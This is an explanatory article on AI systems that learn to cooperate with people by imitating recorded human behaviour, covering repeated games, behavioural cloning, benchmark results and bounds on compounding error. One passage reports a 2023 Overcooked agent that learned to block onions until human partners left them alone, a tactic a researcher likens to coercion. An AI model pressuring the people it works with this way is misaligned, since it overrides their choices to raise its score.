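# Cooperating with people by imitating them, and why the imitation cannot last undetected

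## What it means to cooperate by imitation, and what counts as being detected

Imitation learning trains an AI system on records of what people did, so that it does what they would have done in the same situation. It can teach cooperation as well as solitary skills. An AI that has to work with people can study how those people work with each other, then treat each new partner as one of them would. The partner has nothing to get used to, at least while the imitation is good. Researchers have begun to study, with both mathematics and experiments, how long the imitation stays good and what happens once the partner notices that it no longer is.

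*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) motivates its theorems with a hypothetical hospital that brings in an AI as the second surgeon for complex operations that benefit from two. Any two of the hospital's surgeons can operate together at short notice because they trained in similar ways and share conventions about how to plan and pace the work. But an experienced surgeon may prefer to work fast, since a shorter operation helps the patient recover, while an inexperienced one may prefer to work slowly and cautiously. In the paper's payoff table for an experienced and an inexperienced surgeon, the best outcome comes when the experienced one slows down. On its first day, the AI does not know which kind of colleague it has.

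The surgeons are the *target population*, the group whose members the AI will work with and whose behaviour it copies. A surgeon's *private type* is whatever shapes that surgeon's choices and stays hidden from the other side. Here it is experience, but in other cases it could be preferences, abilities or mental focus under pressure. The records the AI learns from are its *demonstrations*. They show surgeons operating with other surgeons, so they contain no example of how a surgeon treats an AI.

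Each round of this interaction is a complete operation, which can be fast, balanced or cautious. The AI must learn how a surgeon would approach the next operation, given all the operations the pair has done together. The *history* is everything both partners have done so far, the *horizon*, written T, is the number of rounds in the whole collaboration, and the *imitation policy* is the learned rule that turns a history into a choice of action. To learn this policy, the AI would need data from long series of operations by the same pairs, across the full range of surgeons and patients; a large archive of single operations would not be enough.

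The history matters because surgeons can use it to signal to each other. Suppose two surgeons who have just met both work cautiously for the first few operations. One then moves to a balanced pace and later to a fast one, while the other stays cautious. Each can now tell the other's type, although neither has announced it. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call such an opening a handshake. An AI that had learned only the average pace of the hospital's surgeons would get the handshake wrong.

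### The interaction as a repeated game

The hospital is modeled as a repeated game between two players so that claims about it can be proved. In each round, each player picks one of N actions without knowing the other's choice for that round. Each then receives a payoff, a number that depends on both actions and on the player's own private type. The game lasts T rounds. Two small games from Bandyopadhyay and colleagues show what can go right and wrong within a round. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the partner's.

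| Coordination game | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| AI plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| AI plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In the coordination game, both players choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, because a player who switches from B alone gets 0 instead of 1. Two sensible players can therefore get stuck on the worse outcome, and they need a shared convention to reach the better one. There is also an equilibrium in *mixed strategies*, which pick actions at random with fixed probabilities. If each player chooses A one time in three, then A earns the other player 2 × 1/3 on average and B earns 1 × 2/3. These are equal, so neither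 player gains by switching, though both now average only 2/3. An equilibrium is *efficient* if no other equilibrium gives one player more without giving the other less. Here the efficient equilibrium is both playing A.

In the prisoner's dilemma, C stands for cooperating and D for defecting. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, even though it leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. When the game is repeated, a player can make each action depend on what the partner did earlier. Someone who defects against a partner who answers in kind gets 3 once and then, if both go on defecting, 1 a round instead of 2. An imitator has to reproduce strategies that respond to the past in this way. Because each player has two actions, each round has four possible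 outcomes and ten rounds have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories.

Without demonstrations, an AI would have to work out the right response to its partner as it goes along. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee this against an arbitrary partner, even one who always forgives the learner's mistakes. It would help to know that the partner comes from a population of reasonable people, where each person does nearly as well as hindsight allows (consistency) and any two people get about as much as an efficient equilibrium would give them (compatibility). But Bandyopadhyay and colleagues show that even this isn't enough, because a population's conventions can be arbitrary, like which side of the road people drive on, and an outsider has to see them in use.

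### How to measure the difference between a person and a copy

The usual measure in this theory is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. It is 0 when nobody could tell the sources apart and 1 when a single observation always reveals the source. Suppose a surgeon in some situation works fast with probability 0.7 and cautiously with probability 0.3, while the imitation policy has learned 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is 0.1. An observer who sees one choice, and knows that either source is equally likely to have made it, does best by guessing the surgeon after a fast operation and the imitation policy after a cautious one, which is right 55% of the time.

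The distance between a person and a copy can differ greatly depending on whether one compares single actions or histories. Suppose a person tosses a coin to choose between A and B in the first round and then repeats the result, while a copy tosses a fresh coin every round. In any single round, each plays A half the time, so the distance is 0. Over two rounds, the person always produces AA or BB and the copy does so only half the time, so the distance is 0.5. For this reason, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues compare the histories that arise when two members of the population play each other with those that arise when the imitation policy replaces one of them.

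### Whose behaviour the AI copies

Game theorists also use the word "imitation" in a different sense, for copying an opponent's moves. The best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, with which Anatol Rapoport won a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) calls this an unconditional imitation rule, as opposed to rules that copy the opponent only when the opponent has just earned more.

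A tit-for-tat player copies its own partner's previous move. It needs no demonstrations, and it never meets an unfamiliar situation, because there is always a previous move to repeat. Research on such rules also has a different aim. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025), for example, examines the conditions under which an imitator never earns less than its opponent, not whether the imitator could pass for a member of some group. In the hospital, tit-for-tat would be a poor way to fit in. When an experienced colleague sped up, the AI would speed up too, and by the surgeons' convention it would be claiming to be experienced.

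Copying a member of a population is also different from copying a named individual. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system built to impersonate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's personal messages. Twenty friends and colleagues talked to the author and the system at once, and they picked out the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. In so small a sample, that is no evidence that they could tell the two apart. Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish matching a population from matching a particular person, since a model can do the first without doing the second. The AI surgeon's task is easier because it only has to behave as some surgeon at this hospital might, and no colleague expects it to be anyone in particular.

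### Three things that "detected" can mean

People conflate three events when they say an imitator has been found out: the AI's behaviour departs from what a person would do, the partner notices that something is wrong, and the partner concludes that it is dealing with an AI. Each can happen without the next. The conclusion can also come first. The surgeons in the example would presumably know from the start that their new colleague is a machine, but not whether it behaves as a colleague should.

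The departure is the difference between two sets of probabilities, as measured by total variation distance. It can be large without anybody noticing.

The partner can notice only if it is checking in some way. In the model of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, members of the population check to protect themselves against "imposter agents", outsiders who get the handshake right and then stop following the convention. A member tracks how much more the best single action would have earned than the actions taken. This shortfall stays small between two members who stick to the convention. If it passes a threshold, or if the handshake matches no type the member knows, the member abandons the convention and falls back on a strategy that protects its own payoff. *Authentication* is testing of this sort that is built into a population's conventions. The partner never forms a view about what the outsider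 is, and a human surgeon from a hospital with other habits could fail in the same way.

Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) also give a simpler, office example in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*. Alice, a hypothetical team lead, uses an AI assistant in her daily work. The assistant sends terse updates when the pressure is high and assigns tasks unfairly to colleagues who have mentioned personal constraints, so the colleagues stop mentioning them. The assistant does not ask about them, perhaps because nobody in its records of human conversation had withheld such things, and Alice eventually stops using it. Everyone in the story knows that the assistant is an AI. The harm arises because they notice that it does not act as a human assistant would, and change how they treat it.

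Most experiments measure whether people conclude that their partner is an AI, but people can fail to reach that conclusion even when the AI's conversation differs from a person's and they may have sensed the difference. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in groups of three that worked on a task by text chat, then asked 786 participants about their teammates. Participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but they also labelled 27.6% of the real people as AI, a difference too small to distinguish from guessing. Yet a statistical model using the same conversations identified the AI in 95.3% of the groups with one AI and two humans, where random guessing would succeed in a third. Participants may still have sensed a difference, since they rated the AI teammates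 slightly lower for humanness (5.10 against 5.40) and trust (5.22 against 5.47). The comparison with the model is uneven, because participants had not been warned that an AI might be present, and the model had learned from labelled examples, which a person in a single chat does not have.

Cooperation can also suffer when people don't suspect that their partner is a machine. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs described abstract figures to each other over 50 rounds. When the researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions, 59% of its partners thought it was a person, compared with 84% of participants whose partner was human. Yet these mixed pairs chose the right figure less often than human pairs did, and participants rated the AI lower on every question about working with it. This is indirect evidence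 about learned imitation, because GPT-5 was following instructions to seem human and had not learned a policy from demonstrations of the game.

For cooperation, *detection* means the partner finds that the AI is not behaving like a member of the target population. The theory deals mainly with this and with the earlier departure from that population's behavior. How often people say "that was an AI" is a different measure, and it can be low while the partnership is going badly.

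### The claim and its conditions

The central claim about cooperation by imitation is that, if the interaction goes on long enough, a partner is likely to detect the difference between an AI and the people it copies when four conditions hold. The first is that the AI has learned its imitation policy from a limited number of demonstrations. The second is that the people it copies act on the whole history of an interaction. The third is that the AI learns nothing further during the interaction, and the fourth is that the partner can compare its behaviour with that of a real member of the population.

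Each condition rules out a case where the claim could fail. With unlimited demonstrations, the AI could learn the right probabilities for every history that comes up. If surgeons reacted only to the previous operation, the AI would have nine situations to learn, since each of the two surgeons has three possible paces. When they react to the full history, there are 59,049 possible histories after five operations. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024), an earlier version of the hospital paper, links the difficulty of imitation to this dependence on the full history.

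The condition on learning allows a fixed imitation policy to respond to what the partner does, as a surgeon would, but the AI cannot revise the policy when a response turns out badly. An AI that could revise it might repair some of the gaps in its records. The claim also does not cover an AI that stops imitating in time. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose that the AI imitate only for an opening *imitation phase* of T̃ rounds, fewer than T, and then commit to one fixed strategy.

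A partner such as a surgeon who has worked with dozens of colleagues has a good idea of what the next one would do. A stranger in a short text chat has much less to compare with. In the study by Yan and colleagues, participants fell back on cues such as quick replies and a scripted tone, which had little to do with who was an AI.

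## Learning to act like a human teammate from recorded behaviour

To build an AI that works like a member of a group, researchers must choose the group, record its members working together, decide what information the imitation policy gets, train the policy on the records, and test it with people who were not recorded. They have mostly done this with games, which provide complete records and a score. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and a 2025 benchmark compared the methods they introduced.

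### Choosing the people and recording them

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on a limited supply of hints. A team can score up to 25 points, but scores 0 if it makes three mistakes. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, good and bad alike, with an average score of about 16. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, where players follow a shared, written collection of conventions. The released sample averages 23 points. An AI that learned from one of these sites would copy a different population of players from an AI that learned from the other.

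The choice of which population to imitate probably affects who benefits. When Hu and colleagues tested their finished agent with 56 people, the 17 beginners averaged 14.5 points with it and 9.1 with a human expert, while the 14 experts averaged 19.3 with it and 23.1 with another expert. The experts probably scored lower with the agent partly because few experts play on BoardGameArena, and because experts share conventions that they recognise in each other. The groups were small, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a broad population suits an AI that will play with strangers, while a narrow one suits an AI that will join a team with settled habits.

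Records of people cooperating with each other are scarcer outside popular games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen, fill pots with onions and deliver soup. They paid pairs of people to play online and threw out games that ended early or went very badly, which left between 12 and 17 records for each of five kitchens. Removing bad games makes a teammate trained on the rest more capable, but the remaining records represent better-than-average players.

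DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) collected far more data, with 610,608 episodes in a virtual playroom. One person, the setter, turned a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects" into an instruction for a second person, the solver, to carry out. The prompts let the researchers control how often each skill came up, while the wording stayed natural. In one episode, the setter looked at a toy aeroplane and asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver found a blue keyboard there and lifted it, and the episode counted as a success.

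The DeepMind researchers explain why an agent should learn from recorded behaviour before people start rewarding it for doing something useful. If an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a person has to watch about a thousand attempts before giving any feedback the agent can learn something new from. An agent that already acts roughly like a person succeeds often enough for feedback to help.

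### What the policy gets to see

The policy can receive either the current state of the task alone or its whole history. Carroll and colleagues gave theirs the current state, as 64 numbers describing features such as the player's position and the distances to the nearest pot, onion and partner. With so few records, a compact description helps because the policy can treat many similar moments as the same situation. But a policy without memory cannot detect that it has just spent three steps walking into its partner. The Overcooked policies sometimes got stuck this way, and the researchers had to add a rule that made them move at random after three steps in one place. In the hospital, such a policy would have information about the patient but not about how the colleague had worked in earlier operations, so it could not take part in a handshake.

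A policy for playing Hanabi practically has to remember earlier moves, because what players know about their own cards comes from earlier hints. Both Hanabi projects used a neural network that keeps a summary of past moves, so the policy can respond to an unexpected move by its partner.

Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* describes work on Overcooked that a group at the University of California, Berkeley presented in late 2023. Adding the partner's past actions to the AI's input raised scores with human partners by roughly 50% on average, apparently because those actions revealed the partner's strategy. The current state is enough when everything relevant is visible and records are few, but when partners differ in ways that only their past behaviour reveals, the policy needs the history and therefore many more records.

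### Fitting the policy

The standard method is *behavioural cloning*, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters, written θ, and training looks for the parameters that make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise over θ: Σ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

The sum runs over every step t of every record. a_t is the action the person took, h_t is the policy's input at that step, and π_θ(a_t | h_t) is the probability the policy assigns to that action.

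Suppose that in the records, seven of ten surgeons in the same situation worked fast and three worked cautiously. If the policy gives "fast" the probability p, the sum is 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, this is −6.32 at p = 0.6 and reaches its maximum of −6.11 at p = 0.7. At p = 1 it falls to minus infinity, because the policy gives zero probability to something people did. The objective therefore rewards a policy for reproducing the whole spread of human behaviour, not just the most common choice. However, the same long history rarely occurs ten times, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. Errors can also build up in use, because the history then includes the policy's own actions, while in training it comes only from people.

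Once the policy has learned the probabilities, the designer can either draw actions at random from them or always take the most probable one. Hu and colleagues always took the most probable action, and their clone averaged 19.7 points when it played with a copy of itself, compared with 15.9 for the people it had learned from. This choice makes the clone a stronger teammate because it filters out mistakes that individuals make only occasionally, but it also makes the clone a less accurate copy of people. For example, if people work fast in a given situation seven times in ten, an AI surgeon built this way would work fast every time, a total variation distance of 0.3 from their behaviour.

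A clone can play worse than the people it copies. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, discuss chess programs called Maia, each cloned from players in one band of skill. The program cloned from weak players seems to outplay them, but the one cloned from players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of rating points weaker than they are, probably because strong players plan ahead and a clone only predicts the next move.

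### Testing with new partners

The clone of Hu and colleagues predicted 64% of moves in human games it had not seen, but how well a policy predicts people is a poor guide to how well it works with them. Dizdarević and colleagues set up a challenge that gives researchers 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games to learn from. The researchers' agents then play 1,000 games with hidden *human proxies*, programs that the organisers built from their full collection of games to stand in for people. The agents also predict moves in unseen human games, where a lower prediction loss means better predictions.

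| Agent | Learns from the released games? | Mean score, two players | Mean score, three players | Prediction loss, two players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural clone | Yes | 2.12 | 3.31 | 0.86 |
| Clone improved by practice, with a penalty for unhuman play | Yes | 12.76 | 14.03 | 0.96 |
| Agent trained against a clone | Yes | 19.41 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.04 | not tested | 1.33 |
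| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 14.01 | 11.55 | 3.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions in writing | No | 9.91 | 14.62 | not tested |

The clone was the best of these at predicting people but the worst at playing with their proxies. Proxies make such comparisons easy to run and repeat, but they are themselves learned models, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that only games with real people could fully validate them.

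Tests with real people must also account for the participants' learning. Carroll and colleagues assigned each of their 60 participants to a single AI, so nobody carried over habits from one to another. Hu and colleagues had experts alternate between two AIs, which keeps differences in individual skill from distorting the comparison. A score alone doesn't show that people want the partner. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) reports three studies in which 501 participants played a coin-collecting game with agents trained without human data. How warm and competent an agent seemed predicted people's preferences better than the score did. In the last study, people could choose to play another round with the same agent or alone. Other tests of AI teammates could easily add this choice.

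### Acting by the imitation policy itself

The simplest way to use a clone is to let it play as the teammate. In simulated Overcooked, clones did better than agents that had practised only with copies of themselves, but not as well as an agent trained to respond to a clone. The DeepMind playroom agents also acted by imitation, but their training added other objectives and practice with a second learned agent, both of which improved on cloning alone.

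The Hanabi results show that a clone's performance depends heavily on the number of recorded games it learns from. The clone that learned from 1,858 games had a median score of 0, so it and its partner scored nothing in at least half their games. Clones that learned from the full two-player collection averaged about 19 when paired with themselves, but still scored 0 in 11% to 18% of games. Three-player clones, which had fewer than half as many records to learn from, scored 0 in 66% to 76% of games. A task with more forgiving rules would punish the same errors less, because in Hanabi three wrong plays reduce even a good score to 0.

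### Training a second agent against a model of people

A clone can also serve as a practice partner. Carroll and colleagues put one in the kitchen as a fixed part of the environment, then trained a second agent by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The second agent looks for the *best response*, the behaviour that earns the most reward with a partner who acts like the clone, and does not have to copy anyone.

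With real people, this agent scored higher than agents trained only with each other in three of the five kitchens and about the same in the other two. The difference was statistically significant overall, although smaller than in simulation. In some kitchens the agent did better than pairs of people. Carroll and colleagues describe a possible source of the gain in a kitchen with two pots. An agent that had practised with itself used only the top pot and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one. The agent trained against the clone had learned to use both.

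The gain depends on the quality of the clone. Carroll and colleagues saw less benefit in the two kitchens where their clones played badly. A best response can also exploit a clone's peculiarities. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues' best response scored 23.2 with its clone but 21.2 with experts. Training the clone on more records helps. In the two-player challenge, an agent trained with a clone of the released games scored 19.4, while one trained with a clone of the full collection scored 22.6, almost as much as the proxies themselves.

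Such an agent can be a good teammate without acting like a person. Its prediction loss of 10.82 means that it gave almost no probability to many moves that people made. This may not matter to a builder who wants only a high joint score, but it matters to one who needs the AI to fit a population's conventions. The human data was used to model the partner, and nothing keeps the AI's own behaviour close to that of a member of that population.

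The Berkeley work from 2023 moved further from imitation and needed no practice partner. It used offline reinforcement learning, which estimates from existing records what score other sequences of actions would have earned. According to Science News, records of 20 games between people were enough to train the AI. In one version of Overcooked, a team earned double points when the human delivered the soup, but the human didn't know this. The AI learned to put a dish on the counter near its partner, although nobody in the records had passed a plate that way, and its average score was about 50% higher than that of the best comparison method. In another version, it kept blocking the onions until people left them alone. Micah Carroll, who led the 2019 study, told Science News that people might see blocking as coercion. An imitation policy would have been less likely to do this, because it is trained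 to reproduce what people did.

### Planning with a penalty for unhuman play

Planning can improve an agent's choices while a penalty keeps them close to what people do. Jacob and colleagues call their version piKL. It starts from a behavioural clone, the *anchor policy* τ, and looks for a policy π that balances reward against distance from the anchor:

maximise over π: u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

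Here u(π) is the expected payoff and the sum runs over the possible actions. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as π favours actions that people rarely take. The weight λ sets the price of leaving human-like play. For a single choice, if Q(a) is the payoff the planner expects from action a, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Suppose surgeons in a given situation work fast 70% of the time and cautiously 30%, and the planner estimates that working cautiously is worth one unit more. With λ = 10, the AI works cautiously 32% of the time, barely more often than the surgeons. With λ = 1 it does so 54% of the time, and with λ = 0.1 almost always. The AI never takes an action to which the anchor gives zero probability, however high the planner estimates its value. Because λ is measured in units of payoff, its values cannot be compared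 between games with different scoring.

Jacob and colleagues tried this in Diplomacy, where seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and need each other's support, although only one can win. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, had trained a clone on more than 150,000 human games, then let it continue training against itself. Jacob and colleagues point out that cooperation then broke down, so starting from human behaviour is not enough to preserve it. With piKL at λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the clone. With a weaker penalty for departing from human play (λ = 0.001), it scored about 5% more than planning with no penalty and still predicted human moves better.

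In chess, planning with a penalty of this kind predicted human moves better than the clone alone. The strongest Maia program matched 53.2% of human moves on its own and 54.3% with planning. This fits the idea that good players look ahead, so a program must also look ahead to imitate them well.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single λ with a range of values. Each value stands for a type of player, from one who plays just like the clone to one who mostly pursues points. Because the other players' types are unknown, the paper's agent, Diplodocus, plans for the whole range. It uses a low λ for its own moves, except on the first turn, when a higher λ makes its openings look more like people's.

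Two versions of Diplodocus played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, with one AI and six people in each game. They averaged 27% and 26% of the points, where an even share would be 14%, and ranked first and third among players with at least five games. An agent trained as a best response to a clone of human play averaged 23%, but with standard errors of four points, this difference could be chance. An agent trained without human data averaged 13%. The gap was clearer in games among AI programs, where Diplodocus averaged 28% to 29% and the best response averaged 18%. These scores are only partial evidence of cooperation, since a player can also gain points in Diplomacy by betraying an ally. But three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all chose a version of Diplodocus when asked which agent they would most like to cooperate with.

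Hanabi is a purer test because the whole team shares one score. Hu and colleagues used penalised planning to model players of different skill, trained a best response to those models with a penalty, and planned again during play. With 56 players of mixed skill, this agent averaged 17.2 points, compared with 16.7 for a plain best response and 14.5 for human experts. The standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points, so even the lead over the human experts is uncertain. When experts played repeatedly with both AIs, the penalised agent averaged 22.2 points and the plain best response 21.2, with perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence that the penalty improves on a plain best response is therefore stronger in games between programs than in games with people.

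The method also depends on a good anchor. Dizdarević and colleagues made their human proxies by letting clones practise with a similar penalty, after which the two-player clones scored zero in 0.1% of games or fewer. When they applied the method to the 1,858 released games, it scored only 12.8.

### Doing without the records

Strouse and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains many agents, each practising with itself, and saves copies from different stages of training. It then trains one agent to play well with all of them. The early copies are clumsy and the finished ones are skilled, so the new agent practises with a wide variety of partners before it plays with a person. They introduced the method in Overcooked. Dizdarević and colleagues tested it in two-player Hanabi, using 144 saved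 copies. It scored 14.0, more than the clone but less than the agent trained to play with a clone.

Off-belief learning, which also uses no human records, did much better. It trains a sequence of policies with increasingly sophisticated reasoning. It scored 21.0, more than every agent that learned from the released two-player games but a point and a half less than an agent trained against a clone of the full collection. The first comparison seems to weaken the argument that an outsider must see a population's conventions in use, though the second still supports it. Much of good Hanabi play may follow from the rules, in which case arbitrary conventions account for only a small part of the score. Conventions could matter more in a hospital, where a slow start may signal inexperience by convention alone.

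Like GPT-5 in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning language model from early 2025, was given written prompts rather than demonstrations. A description of the players' conventions raised its two-player score from 5.4 to 9.9, though its median stayed at 0. With three players, the description made almost no difference, but R1 still had the highest score of any agent in the challenge. It played only 100 games in each setting, and we can infer little from the results about the stronger models released since.

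### How long the interactions lasted

All of these results come from short interactions.

| Experiment | People | Time with one AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, Overcooked | 60 | Five kitchens, 400 time steps in each |
| McKee and colleagues, coin game | 501 | One to three rounds of a minute |
| Hu and colleagues, mixed players | 56 | One game of Hanabi |
| Hu and colleagues, experts | A group of experts | About ten games of Hanabi at most |
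| Bakhtin and colleagues, Diplomacy | 62 | One game of up to a few hours at a time |

The demonstrations are short too. The DeepMind playroom episodes lasted 55 seconds on average and at most two minutes, and a two-player Hanabi game in the released collection takes about 65 moves. A policy trained on such records gets no examples of two people adjusting to each other over weeks. Some people in the Diplomacy tournament played more than 50 games, but everyone was anonymous, so they could not build a relationship with a particular agent across games. The Hanabi experts came closest to a lasting partnership, since they knew which AI they had in each game and played with it several times. But Hu and colleagues averaged the scores over all those games, so the results don't show whether the teams improved or got worse over time.

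## How imitation errors grow with the length of the interaction

A policy that chooses as a person would 99 times in 100 can still go badly wrong in a long interaction, because one error makes others more likely. Suppose the AI surgeon is partway through a handshake with a new colleague and speeds up one operation too early. The colleague reacts, and the pair now has a history that no pair of surgeons in the records produced. The records give the policy little guidance in this situation, so its next choice is more likely to be wrong, which takes the pair even further from the records. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Estimates of how fast it grows with the number of rounds vary widely, depending on assumptions about the task, the learner and the partner.

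### From one slip to a quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard result. If a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, the imitating policy's expected total penalty exceeds the person's by at most T²ε. Here ε is the average probability that the policy picks a different action from the person's, in situations that people themselves get into.

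Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation for a policy that errs with probability ε at every step. Its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), because it must first get through t − 1 steps without one. In the worst case it never recovers, and it loses everything from step t to the end, which is T − t + 1 steps. Summing over t gives

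expected loss ≤ Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1) ≤ ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

The length is squared because a longer task gives more chances to make the first error and leaves more steps after it in which losses can accumulate. The calculations below use an error rate of 1%.

| Steps | Expected errors if each stays isolated | Expected steps lost if the policy never recovers | The bound T²ε |
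|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37 | 100 |

Each time the interaction doubles in length, from 10 to 20 steps and from 20 to 40, the loss nearly quadruples. Beyond 40 steps the loss grows more slowly, because it cannot exceed T, the number of steps in the interaction.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training, the program always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous output, so a wrong item can cause errors in later ones. If the program errs 1% of the time in training, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100 items, compared with one if mistakes did not affect later items.

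Checking a clone only against unseen human records is like testing this program only with correct inputs. The check measures ε, which excludes what happens after the clone's own errors. This may partly explain why the Hanabi clone trained on 1,858 games was the best agent in its challenge at predicting human moves and the worst at playing.

The total variation distance between whole histories grows more slowly than the cost. Once the AI makes a choice the person would not have made, the two histories differ, and later errors cannot make them count as more different. If the AI's choice in each round is within distance ε of the person's, the distance over T rounds is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε at 0.01, this bound is about 0.10 after 10 rounds and 0.63 after 100. So even an AI that recovers well from its errors can become easy to distinguish from a person, given enough rounds.

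### Whether a slip can be repaired

The quadratic bound allows for a policy that never recovers from a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also consider tasks where recovery is possible. They define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. The policy's extra cost is then at most uTε, provided the error rate ε holds in the situations the policy itself creates. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road can usually steer back within seconds, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

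In a repeated game, u depends on the partner. If the partner overlooks a slip, it spoils about one round. If the partner responds by abandoning the convention for good, the slip can spoil all the remaining rounds, and the quadratic growth returns.

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get a low error rate in the situations that the policy creates. The policy acts, an expert states what they would have done in each situation that came up, and the designer adds these answers to the records and trains the policy again. DAgger did better than earlier methods on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros.

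A hospital could do something similar by having the AI operate with surgeons and asking other surgeons to review the histories. The records would then include the histories that the AI's own oddities produce and how colleagues reacted to them. But early versions of the AI would make their mistakes in real operations. The AI would also be learning from its own interactions with people, whereas the central claim about imitation concerns an AI that learns only from people's interactions with each other.

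Asking an expert doesn't always help. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, with S possible situations and K episodes of T steps each, no learner can guarantee an expected loss below the order of ST²/K. This holds even if the expert is perfectly predictable and the learner may query the expert during all K episodes. Some situations will not have come up in those episodes, so the learner won't know what the expert would do in them or where each action would lead. In the tasks constructed for the proof, a learner that chooses the wrong action cannot recover.

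This result is stronger than Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic growth, which concerns a particular copy that errs with probability ε. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that ordinary cloning would reproduce the expert in that example perfectly from a single record.

### When the horizon matters less

The loss can grow more slowly with T if the learner knows how the environment responds to every action. With that knowledge and a predictable expert, Rajaraman and colleagues reduced the loss from the order of ST²/K to ST^(3/2)/K or better. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) showed that the power 3/2 is the best possible when there are at least three situations. This approach is useful for a robot with an accurate simulator but offers little to an AI surgeon, whose environment is largely the colleague. The AI would already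 have to know how the colleague reacts to every history.

A more surprising result comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They studied cloning with the objective given in the previous section. They assume that the learner chooses from a set of candidate policies, written Π, and that one of these candidates behaves exactly as the expert does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy it learns from K episodes then satisfies

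Σ (√p(h) − √q(h))² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / K

Here p(h) and q(h) are the probabilities of a complete history h under the expert and under the copy, and |Π| is the number of candidates. The left side is the *squared Hellinger distance*, another measure of the difference between two sources. The total variation distance is at most the square root of the squared Hellinger distance.

T does not appear on the right side. If the learner has a million candidate policies and wants to be 95% sure of a total variation distance of at most 0.1, about 3,400 episodes are enough, whether each lasts ten rounds or ten thousand. For the bound to be independent of length, the number of candidates must not grow with T either. Foster and colleagues expect this condition to hold when a policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the learner fits a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows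 in proportion to T, and the bound depends on length again.

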